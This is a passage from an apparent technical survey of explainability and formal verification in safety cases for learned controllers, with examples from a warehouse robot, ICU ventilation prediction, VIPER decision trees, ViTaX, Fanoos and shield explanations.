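Developers have an incentive to claim more for explanations than certifiers would accept. *WorldGuide*, for example, claims that heatmaps demonstrated immunity to visual distractions. That is at least specific enough to test. A claim like "Our robot is safe because it explains its decisions" is harder to refute because it doesn't specify any behaviour or conditions.

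McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, warn that people will place unjustified trust in a system if its developers present explanations as more rigorous or complete than they are. Like Hatherley and colleagues, they distinguish explaining an output from justifying it, and they trace the justification to people's decisions. A model may give a feature a large weight because that worked well in training, but people chose the training data and decided which errors were acceptable. Someone who wants to know whether a robot should have driven at a particular speed has to ask those people.

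A neural network that nobody can read is also not necessarily unsafe. A readable controller that often fails to detect people would be more dangerous than an unreadable one that rarely does. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) treats explainability as one of several things that affect safety, along with performance, robustness, data quality and user interface design.

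Some developers make the more modest claim that their system is auditable, meaning that someone can later reconstruct what it did and why. Uber's test car met this standard very well but was still unsafe. Investigators could follow its changing classifications, predicted paths and braking decisions to within a tenth of a second.

The audit was still valuable because it helped identify faults that Uber's engineers could fix. They changed the software so that it considers pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, keeps an object's earlier positions when it reclassifies the object, and brakes in an emergency even if braking can't prevent the crash.

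The quality of an audit depends on what the log contains. Uber's car logged the classifications that its software used to plan a path. A log of written reasoning from a model such as Alpamayo-R1 is weaker evidence, because the model's path may not depend on that reasoning.

### Explanations as evidence in a safety case

Explanations can legitimately support a safety claim as part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument divides an overall claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. A reader can then see which claim each piece of evidence supports and what is missing.

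Jia and colleagues build part of a safety case for a neural network that predicts whether an intensive care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator in the next hour. Removing the breathing tube too early may mean urgently putting it back, while waiting too long prolongs discomfort and increases the risk of pneumonia. The network was better than simpler models at telling ready patients from others. Given one of each, it ranked them correctly about 92 per cent of the time, against 83 per cent for logistic regression, which people can read directly. The researchers chose the network and used post-hoc explanations to support three claims about it.

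One of the researchers' claims is that they chose suitable training data. They had trained two versions of the network, one with and one without data from patients whose breathing tubes had to be reinserted. They then picked a patient for whom only the version trained without this group gave the right answer, and calculated which training examples had pushed the other version towards its mistake. Three of the 15 most harmful examples came from this group, so the researchers left it out. Excluding these patients makes medical sense, since they may have come off the ventilator too early, but a single test patient is weak evidence for the decision.

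Another claim is that the network relies on medically relevant information. Averaged over the whole dataset, the influence scores were highest for the patient's level of sedation, followed by the oxygen setting, and low for ethnicity, gender and age. This matched the medical literature and clinicians' expectations, which makes the explanation plausible but doesn't show that the scores are faithful to the network. The researchers therefore list the choice of scoring method as a separate claim that needs justification. An average can also hide a small group of patients for whom age matters a lot.

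The last claim is that the network is robust, meaning here that small changes to its inputs don't easily alter its prediction. For one patient, the researchers generated three counterfactuals in which the network switched from "continue ventilation" to "ready". Each changed at least five inputs, which they take as a sign of robustness for that patient. They acknowledge that one patient isn't enough. Even for that patient, the three examples don't rule out another that changes only one input. A verification program might be able to settle this by checking every permitted change to a single input.

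These weaknesses are easy to find because the safety case ties each explanation to a specific claim. Jia and colleagues leave several other claims open, such as those about data quality and software correctness, and say clinical trials will often be necessary too. They conclude that explanations are valuable in a safety case but can't assure safety by themselves.

McDermid and colleagues add that different people need explanations at different times. A regulator might want an account of the whole model before it enters service, a remote pilot needs a reason for one output while there is still time to act on it, and an investigator needs an explanation after an accident. A safety case should therefore specify who will use each explanation and when.

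### A safety case for the mobile robot

Suppose the mobile robot from earlier sections works in a warehouse and has a learned controller, a shield and a laser scanner that measures the distance *d* to the nearest person. The overall claim is that the robot is never moving when it touches someone.

The shield described in the previous section assumed that the person stands still. If people may walk towards the robot at up to 1.6 m/s, the shield also has to allow for the distance they cover before the robot stops:

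0.3*v* + *v*²/4 + 1.6 × (0.3 + *v*/2) ≤ *d*.

The 0.3 seconds comprise 0.1 seconds until the shield's next check and 0.2 seconds for the robot to react. At 1 m/s, the robot now needs a gap of 1.83 m instead of 0.55 m. The table lists the smaller claims that the safety case would have to support.

| Claim | Evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The shield's rule always leaves enough room to stop | Proof | A permitted speed and distance at which the robot can't stop in time |
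| The robot starts braking within 0.3 seconds, including the wait for the shield's next check, and brakes at 2 m/s² or more | Brake tests on every floor surface, with the heaviest load | A wet patch where it brakes at 1 m/s² |
| The scanner detects people reliably enough | Tests with people standing, crouching and carrying boxes | More missed people than the safety case allows |
| Nobody approaches faster than 1.6 m/s | Site rules and measurements | Someone running |
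| The controller slows for people and not for floor markings | Explanations, followed by tests that remove the person or the marking | The robot keeps its speed near a person on a plain floor |
| Operators restart the robot only when its path is clear | Explanations and training, followed by tests of what operators do | An operator who restarts it with someone in the way |

Explanations appear only in the last two rows, and each must be followed by a test. The overall claim depends on the proof of the shield's rule, which no number of faithful explanations of the controller could replace. Removing the explanation of why the controller slows down would not weaken the claim, because the shield stops the robot whatever the controller is responding to.

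The claim about floor markings is still worth including because a controller that ignores people on plain floors will make the shield intervene constantly, and the shield does not prevent other hazards, such as a load falling off when the robot brakes hard. Explanations can also help refute other claims in the table. If counterfactual tests show that the controller slows only for standing people, engineers have a reason to check whether the scanner misses crouching people.

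The operator shouldn't count as a safeguard against collisions, because half a second is too little time to react reliably. For slower problems, such as a robot that has stopped across a fire exit, the operator has minutes to respond. An explanation of why the robot stopped could help the operator respond sooner, and engineers could measure how much sooner.

After retraining the controller, engineers have to generate the explanations again and repeat the tests that go with them, but the proof of the shield's rule still holds because it doesn't depend on the controller's weights. If heavier loads in the warehouse reduce the robot's braking deceleration to 1.5 m/s², every explanation of the controller could remain true while the robot no longer stops in time.

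## Can explanations themselves carry formal guarantees?

In the warehouse robot's safety case, engineers had to follow each explanation with a test because nothing guaranteed the explanation was true. Some explanations come with a proof, but what is guaranteed varies greatly between approaches. Researchers have trained controllers that people can read and computers can verify, proved that explanations of particular actions are correct, and explained safety guarantees they had already proved.

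### Turning a neural network into a decision tree

A decision tree picks an action through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as "is the person closer than 1.2 m?" People can read a small tree, and verification programs can check one quickly because it consists of simple thresholds. But good trees are hard to train by trial and error. In 2018, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a method called VIPER, which trains a neural network first and then uses it to teach a tree:

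1. Run the trained network on the task and log each state with the network's action.
2. Weight each state by how much worse the worst action is than the network's action, according to the learned function Q.
3. Draw a training set in which heavily weighted states appear more often, and train a tree to copy the network's actions.
4. Run the tree on the task, add the states it reaches to the log with the action the network would have taken there, and return to step 2.
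5. After a set number of rounds, keep the best tree.

The tree has to run the task itself because its errors take it to states that the network never reaches. The weighting makes the tree accurate where mistakes matter most. In the third section's invented car example, the best and worst actions differ by 18 points when the car ahead brakes hard and by 1 point on an empty road, so VIPER would sample the braking situation 18 times as often.

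On the Atari game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes, counting both tests and final actions, that achieved the maximum score. An earlier method without the weighting needed 7,967 nodes to reach the same score. For each of five random states, a program took under three seconds to calculate how far the inputs could change before the tree's action changed. The same check on a neural network took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes for four of the states and had not finished after an hour for the fifth.

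To prove that a tree never loses, the researchers also needed equations for the ball's motion. They didn't have these for the Atari game, so they wrote a simplified version of Pong. A tree with 31 nodes played it perfectly in tests, but the verification program found that if the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle may swing back and forth and miss it. The researchers found where the tree was choosing a bad action and added a test at the top to override it. They then proved that the repaired tree never loses.

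The original neural network didn't fail in this case, although the researchers couldn't tell whether it had other faults. The proof covers only the tree, so engineers have to install the tree itself as the controller.

The proofs also rely on approximations. A tree with one test and two actions was enough for a perfect score at balancing a pole on a cart, but the proof that the pole stays up covers only the first ten time steps and treats the cart's motion as linear. On a similar task, a tree with a perfect score wasn't stable, and the researchers had to train another from a different teacher to prove stability near the upright position.

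Anyone can read a decision tree with one test and two actions, but VIPER's tree for a simulated running robot needed 9,757 nodes and still scored 4 per cent less than the neural network. An operator could follow the tests behind a single action, since a well-balanced tree of that size needs only about 13 of them. But nobody could read all 4,879 paths through the tree and spot one that leads to a dangerous action.

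More recent work has the same problem. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used trees to describe shields for simulated highway driving, and one shield needed a tree with 555 nodes. They measure a tree's explainability by its number of nodes, which is reasonable for comparing trees but doesn't show how large a tree people can understand.

### Proving which inputs forced an action

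If a tree would be too large, engineers can keep the neural network and prove that an explanation of one of its actions is correct. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir et al., 2023) defines an explanation as a set of inputs whose current values guarantee the action, whatever values the other inputs take. The set is minimal if removing any input from it would break this guarantee.

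For example, the robot in the third section brakes when a person is near and the robot is moving fast or carrying a load. Suppose all three conditions are true when it brakes.

| Inputs held fixed | Can the others stop it from braking? | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| Person near | Yes, if it is slow and empty | No |
| Fast, loaded | Yes, if nobody is near | No |
| Person near, fast | No | Yes |
| Person near, loaded | No | Yes |

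There are two minimal explanations here, both correct. An operator who reads only "a person was near and I was moving fast" might wrongly expect the robot to keep going when it is slow and loaded.

To find a minimal explanation, a program starts with all inputs fixed and tries to free them one at a time. If it frees the load first, the robot still has to brake, so the load stays free. Freeing the speed as well would allow a slow, empty robot to continue, so the speed has to stay fixed, and so does the person input. The result is "person near, fast". If the program had started with the speed, it would have found "person near, loaded", so the operator's explanation can depend on the arbitrary order in which the program tries the inputs.

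The program can try every combination of three yes-or-no inputs, but with continuous sensor readings it needs a verification program to search for values of the free inputs that would change the action. The guarantee applies only to the exact values that the explanation fixes, so if the explanation includes a speed of 1.2 m/s, the guarantee doesn't cover 1.1 m/s.

Bassan and her co-authors extend the method to sequences of actions. If the robot can't drop its load while driving, fixing "loaded" at the first step also fixes it at every later step, so the explanation needs to include it only once. The researchers tested this on controllers for a grid game and for TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. In the grid game, explaining each step separately required 34 inputs on average. Using the connections between steps reduced this to 18, and both methods took about a second. Finding the smallest possible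 explanation took 39 seconds on average but reduced the number to 7. In one eight-step run, fixing five of the 64 inputs was enough to force the whole path.

These explanations are certain in a way that heatmaps are not, but they don't guarantee that the robot's behavior is safe. Suppose a program proved that the mobile robot always commands 1.8 m/s when its gap reading is 1.0 m, whatever its other sensors read. An engineer would still have to compare the gap with the stopping distance to notice the danger.

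### Ruling out one dangerous mistake

In *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) account for danger in the explanation by letting the user name the mistake that matters most. For a network that reads traffic signs, this might be mistaking a stop sign for a 60 km/h limit. Their method, ViTaX, ranks the inputs by how strongly they affect the score for "60 km/h". A verification program then finds how many of the top-ranked inputs can change at once, by up to a chosen amount, without the score for "60 km/h" exceeding the score for "stop".

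The guarantee is that the network will still score "stop" above "60 km/h" if the specified inputs change by up to a given amount, in any combination. It applies only if the rest of the image stays the same, and the network could still classify the sign as a third type.

On images of traffic signs, ViTaX's explanations included about 31 inputs on average and took 47 seconds each. An earlier method, VeriX, which guards against every possible mistake, included 765 inputs and took nearly 26 minutes. Wang and colleagues count shorter explanations as better, but a short explanation may mean that the network is fragile, because ViTaX looks for the largest group of top-ranked inputs that can change without causing the mistake. They acknowledge that a very fragile network produces a tiny or empty explanation. An operator could mistake this for an especially clear one.

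In a separate test, the researchers kept the explanation's inputs fixed and replaced parts of the rest of the image with parts of the dangerous alternative. The network made the named mistake in 30 per cent of trials. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which covers only changes to the explanation's inputs, but it might surprise an operator who heard that the explanation was "formally verified".

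The researchers also applied ViTaX to a network that predicts steering for a taxiing aircraft. Its explanations highlighted the white lines near the centre of the image for small steering changes and features further ahead for larger ones. Each explanation covers a single image, so it doesn't show where the aircraft will go next.

### Answering an operator's questions with a verified search

Operators may also want to ask about a kind of behaviour instead of one action. *Fanoos* (Bayani and Mitsch, 2020) lets users ask a learned controller questions such as "when do you move at high speed?" or "what do you do when you are close to the target?" Hayes and Shah's software, described in the third section, answered similar questions from a log, so it could miss anything that wasn't recorded. Fanoos instead searches the whole range of inputs the user specifies.

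It does this by dividing the inputs into boxes and bounding the controller's output over each box, as in the sixth section. The small network in that section sets a speed of *d* − 0.2 m/s when a person is between 1.0 and 1.2 m away. Suppose an operator asks when it drives faster than 0.9 m/s in that range. With the simplest bounds and boxes 5 cm wide, the program obtains these results:

| Distance (m) | Highest possible speed (m/s) | Included in the answer? |
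|---|---|---|
| 1.00 to 1.05 | 0.90 | No |
| 1.05 to 1.10 | 0.95 | Yes |
| 1.10 to 1.15 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 1.15 to 1.20 | 1.05 | Yes |

The answer is "between 1.05 and 1.2 m", although the robot exceeds 0.9 m/s only above 1.1 m. Fanoos may include situations that don't belong in the answer, but it doesn't leave out any that do. So if the operator asks when the robot drives faster than 1.1 m/s in this range and the search finds nothing, that proves it never does. The proof covers one command at a time, so it has the same limits as the speed bound in the sixth section.

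Fanoos then describes the boxes with phrases from a prepared list, and the user can request more or less detail. It can also answer questions about what the controller "usually" does, but it answers these by sampling. Users need to notice the word "usually" in the question to know that the answer has no guarantee.

Bayani and Mitsch tested Fanoos on a controller that balances a double pendulum on a cart. In one sample answer, the first line alone combines five conditions on the angles and speeds of the two poles and the cart, and covers about 12 per cent of the relevant situations. An engineer could use this answer, but it is probably too complex for an operator who has only a few seconds to read it. The tests used computer-generated questions and requests, so they don't show whether people understand the answers.

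### Explaining what a shield allows

The mobile robot's shield follows a one-line rule, but many shields are large tables of permitted actions that are as hard to read as a neural network. Rieder and colleagues explain these tables. They use a model of the robot and its surroundings to calculate the risk of each action in each state. This risk is the probability of breaking the safety property if the robot takes that action and then always takes the safest action available. An action is safe if its risk is no higher than a threshold the user sets.

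They then sort the states into four classes. The table applies these classes to the mobile robot as it moves at 1.8 m/s towards a stationary person. The threshold is zero, and the robot can either brake or keep its speed. It needs 1.17 m if it brakes at once and 1.35 m if it waits 0.1 seconds for the next check.

| Gap | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | Safe | Both actions leave room to stop |
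| 1.2 m | Critical | Only braking leaves room to stop |
| 1.0 m | Dangerous | Even braking at once is too late |
| 0 m | Unsafe | The robot has hit the person |

The explanation has three levels. A decision tree shows why the current state belongs to its class, for instance because the person is less than 1.35 m away. A second tree shows which actions the shield allows. If the operator asks why the shield blocked a particular action, a third diagram shows the most likely ways that action would lead to a violation, even if the robot did everything right afterwards.

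Rieder and colleagues tested the method on a game in which an agent crosses slippery ice without falling into holes, on highway driving, and on an aircraft that has to stay near the centre line while taxiing. These are some of the results for driving and taxiing:

| Task | Size of the shield's table | Nodes in one tree | Nodes in the state tree | Average nodes in an action tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
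| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |

Splitting the explanation clearly helps on average, but some trees are still large. With two lanes and variable speed, one action tree had 81 nodes. The paper's appendix gives slightly different sizes for the three-lane task, with nearly 70 nodes in the state tree. The trees are also smaller partly because people supplied useful quantities for the tests, such as the distance to the nearest vehicle in the same lane.

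These trees match the shield in every state of the model, unlike a tree that only imitates a neural network. However, they don't explain the learned controller, so an operator can find out why the shield blocked an action but not why the controller proposed it.

Even so, this information could be very useful. In the cyclist test in the fourth section, for instance, telling the safety driver that the backup system had intervened would have corrected the driver's false belief.

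The word "safe" can also mislead when the threshold is above zero. In the ice game, the threshold was 7.5 per cent. An agent in such a game might always have two options: wait without risk, or take a shortcut that has a 5 per cent chance of a fall and otherwise returns it to the same place. The calculation assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible after each action, so the shortcut's risk is always 5 per cent and the shield always allows it. An agent that takes the shortcut ten times has about a 40 per cent chance of falling, even though the display would label each choice safe.

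### Using a proof as an explanation

A certifier needs to know both what a guarantee covers and why it holds. *Formal Artifacts as Explanations for System Correctness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Mitsch, 2022) argues that formal models and proofs can themselves provide this explanation. Computer-checked proofs may have millions of steps, but their main ideas are often short.

An invariant is a statement that stays true as long as the system runs. For a robot approaching a stationary person, it could be "the gap is at least as long as the stopping distance". The proof has three parts: the statement is true at the start, every cycle of the shield keeps it true, and the robot can't hit the person while it is true. A certifier can read this outline first, then examine any part that seems doubtful in detail. An operator could remember the short version, that the robot always keeps enough room to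 stop.

The outline also helps a certifier find the assumptions. Mitsch recommends splitting a system into components and writing down each one's assumptions and guarantees. The warehouse robot's safety case already does something similar for the shield, scanner and brakes.

A proof can also succeed for a bad reason, which Mitsch lists as a remaining problem. If the model assumes that nobody ever comes within 3 m of the robot, it is easy to prove that the robot never hits anyone. An operator who knows only that engineers "proved the robot safe" cannot tell this proof from a useful one.

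Mitsch also describes software that turns a model into conditions that a monitor can check while the robot runs. In the mobile robot's model, braking reduces the robot's speed by at least 0.2 m/s every tenth of a second. If the speed falls by only 0.1 m/s in that time, the floor may be wet, and the monitor can report that the robot no longer matches the model.

That warning may come too late, because the monitor can measure the brakes only while the robot is braking. At 1 m/s, the shield allows a gap of 0.55 m to a stationary person, but with half the braking the robot needs 0.80 m. The robot could test its brakes gently whenever it enters a new area. If the test shows weaker braking, the shield can switch to a stricter rule, which would lower the permitted speed at 0.55 m from 1 m/s to about 0.79 m/s. The guarantee then doesn't depend on the operator reacting to a message.

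### What an operator's display should include

A label such as "formally verified" leaves out nearly everything an operator needs to know. For the warehouse robot, a more useful display might include the following:

| Part of the display | Example |
|---|---|
| What the guarantee covers | The robot will not be moving when it touches a person |
| What it doesn't cover | Falling loads, damaged goods, or a robot that blocks an exit |
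| Conditions the robot is checking | Brakes passed their test 10 minutes ago; scanner is on |
| Conditions it assumes | Nobody runs; the scanner detects everyone |
| Warning | Guarantee suspended: brakes too weak. Robot is stopping; keep people away |

The display has to show checked and assumed conditions separately. A monitor can detect that the scanner has lost power, but it can't detect a person the scanner has missed. A single green light for "guarantee active" would therefore wrongly imply that every condition had been checked. If the guarantee is probabilistic, the display should also give the risk over a whole trip or shift, because a small risk per action can add up, as in the ice game.

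Operators can learn the property and the assumptions in training, so during a shift the display only has to show what has changed. The warning should include how the robot is responding and what the operator should do, since an operator who reads only "model mismatch" may not know whether to press the stop button.

The warnings also have to be rare enough that people take them seriously. A monitor that checks one condition ten times a second makes 288,000 checks in an eight-hour shift. At one false alarm per 100,000 checks, a supervisor of 20 robots would get about 58 false alarms per shift.

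These suggestions need testing, and the research in this section offers little evidence about operators. Rieder and colleagues leave a user study to future work. A useful study would have operators supervise the robot both when the guarantee's conditions hold and when one has failed, for example on a wet floor. One group would see only the label "formally verified", and the other would see the conditions and warnings. If the detailed display works, its users should intervene more often than the other group on a wet floor but not on a dry one. The study should include failures that the monitor can't detect, such as a person the scanner misses, because a display that helps operators respond to warnings could also make them less watchful when there is no warning.
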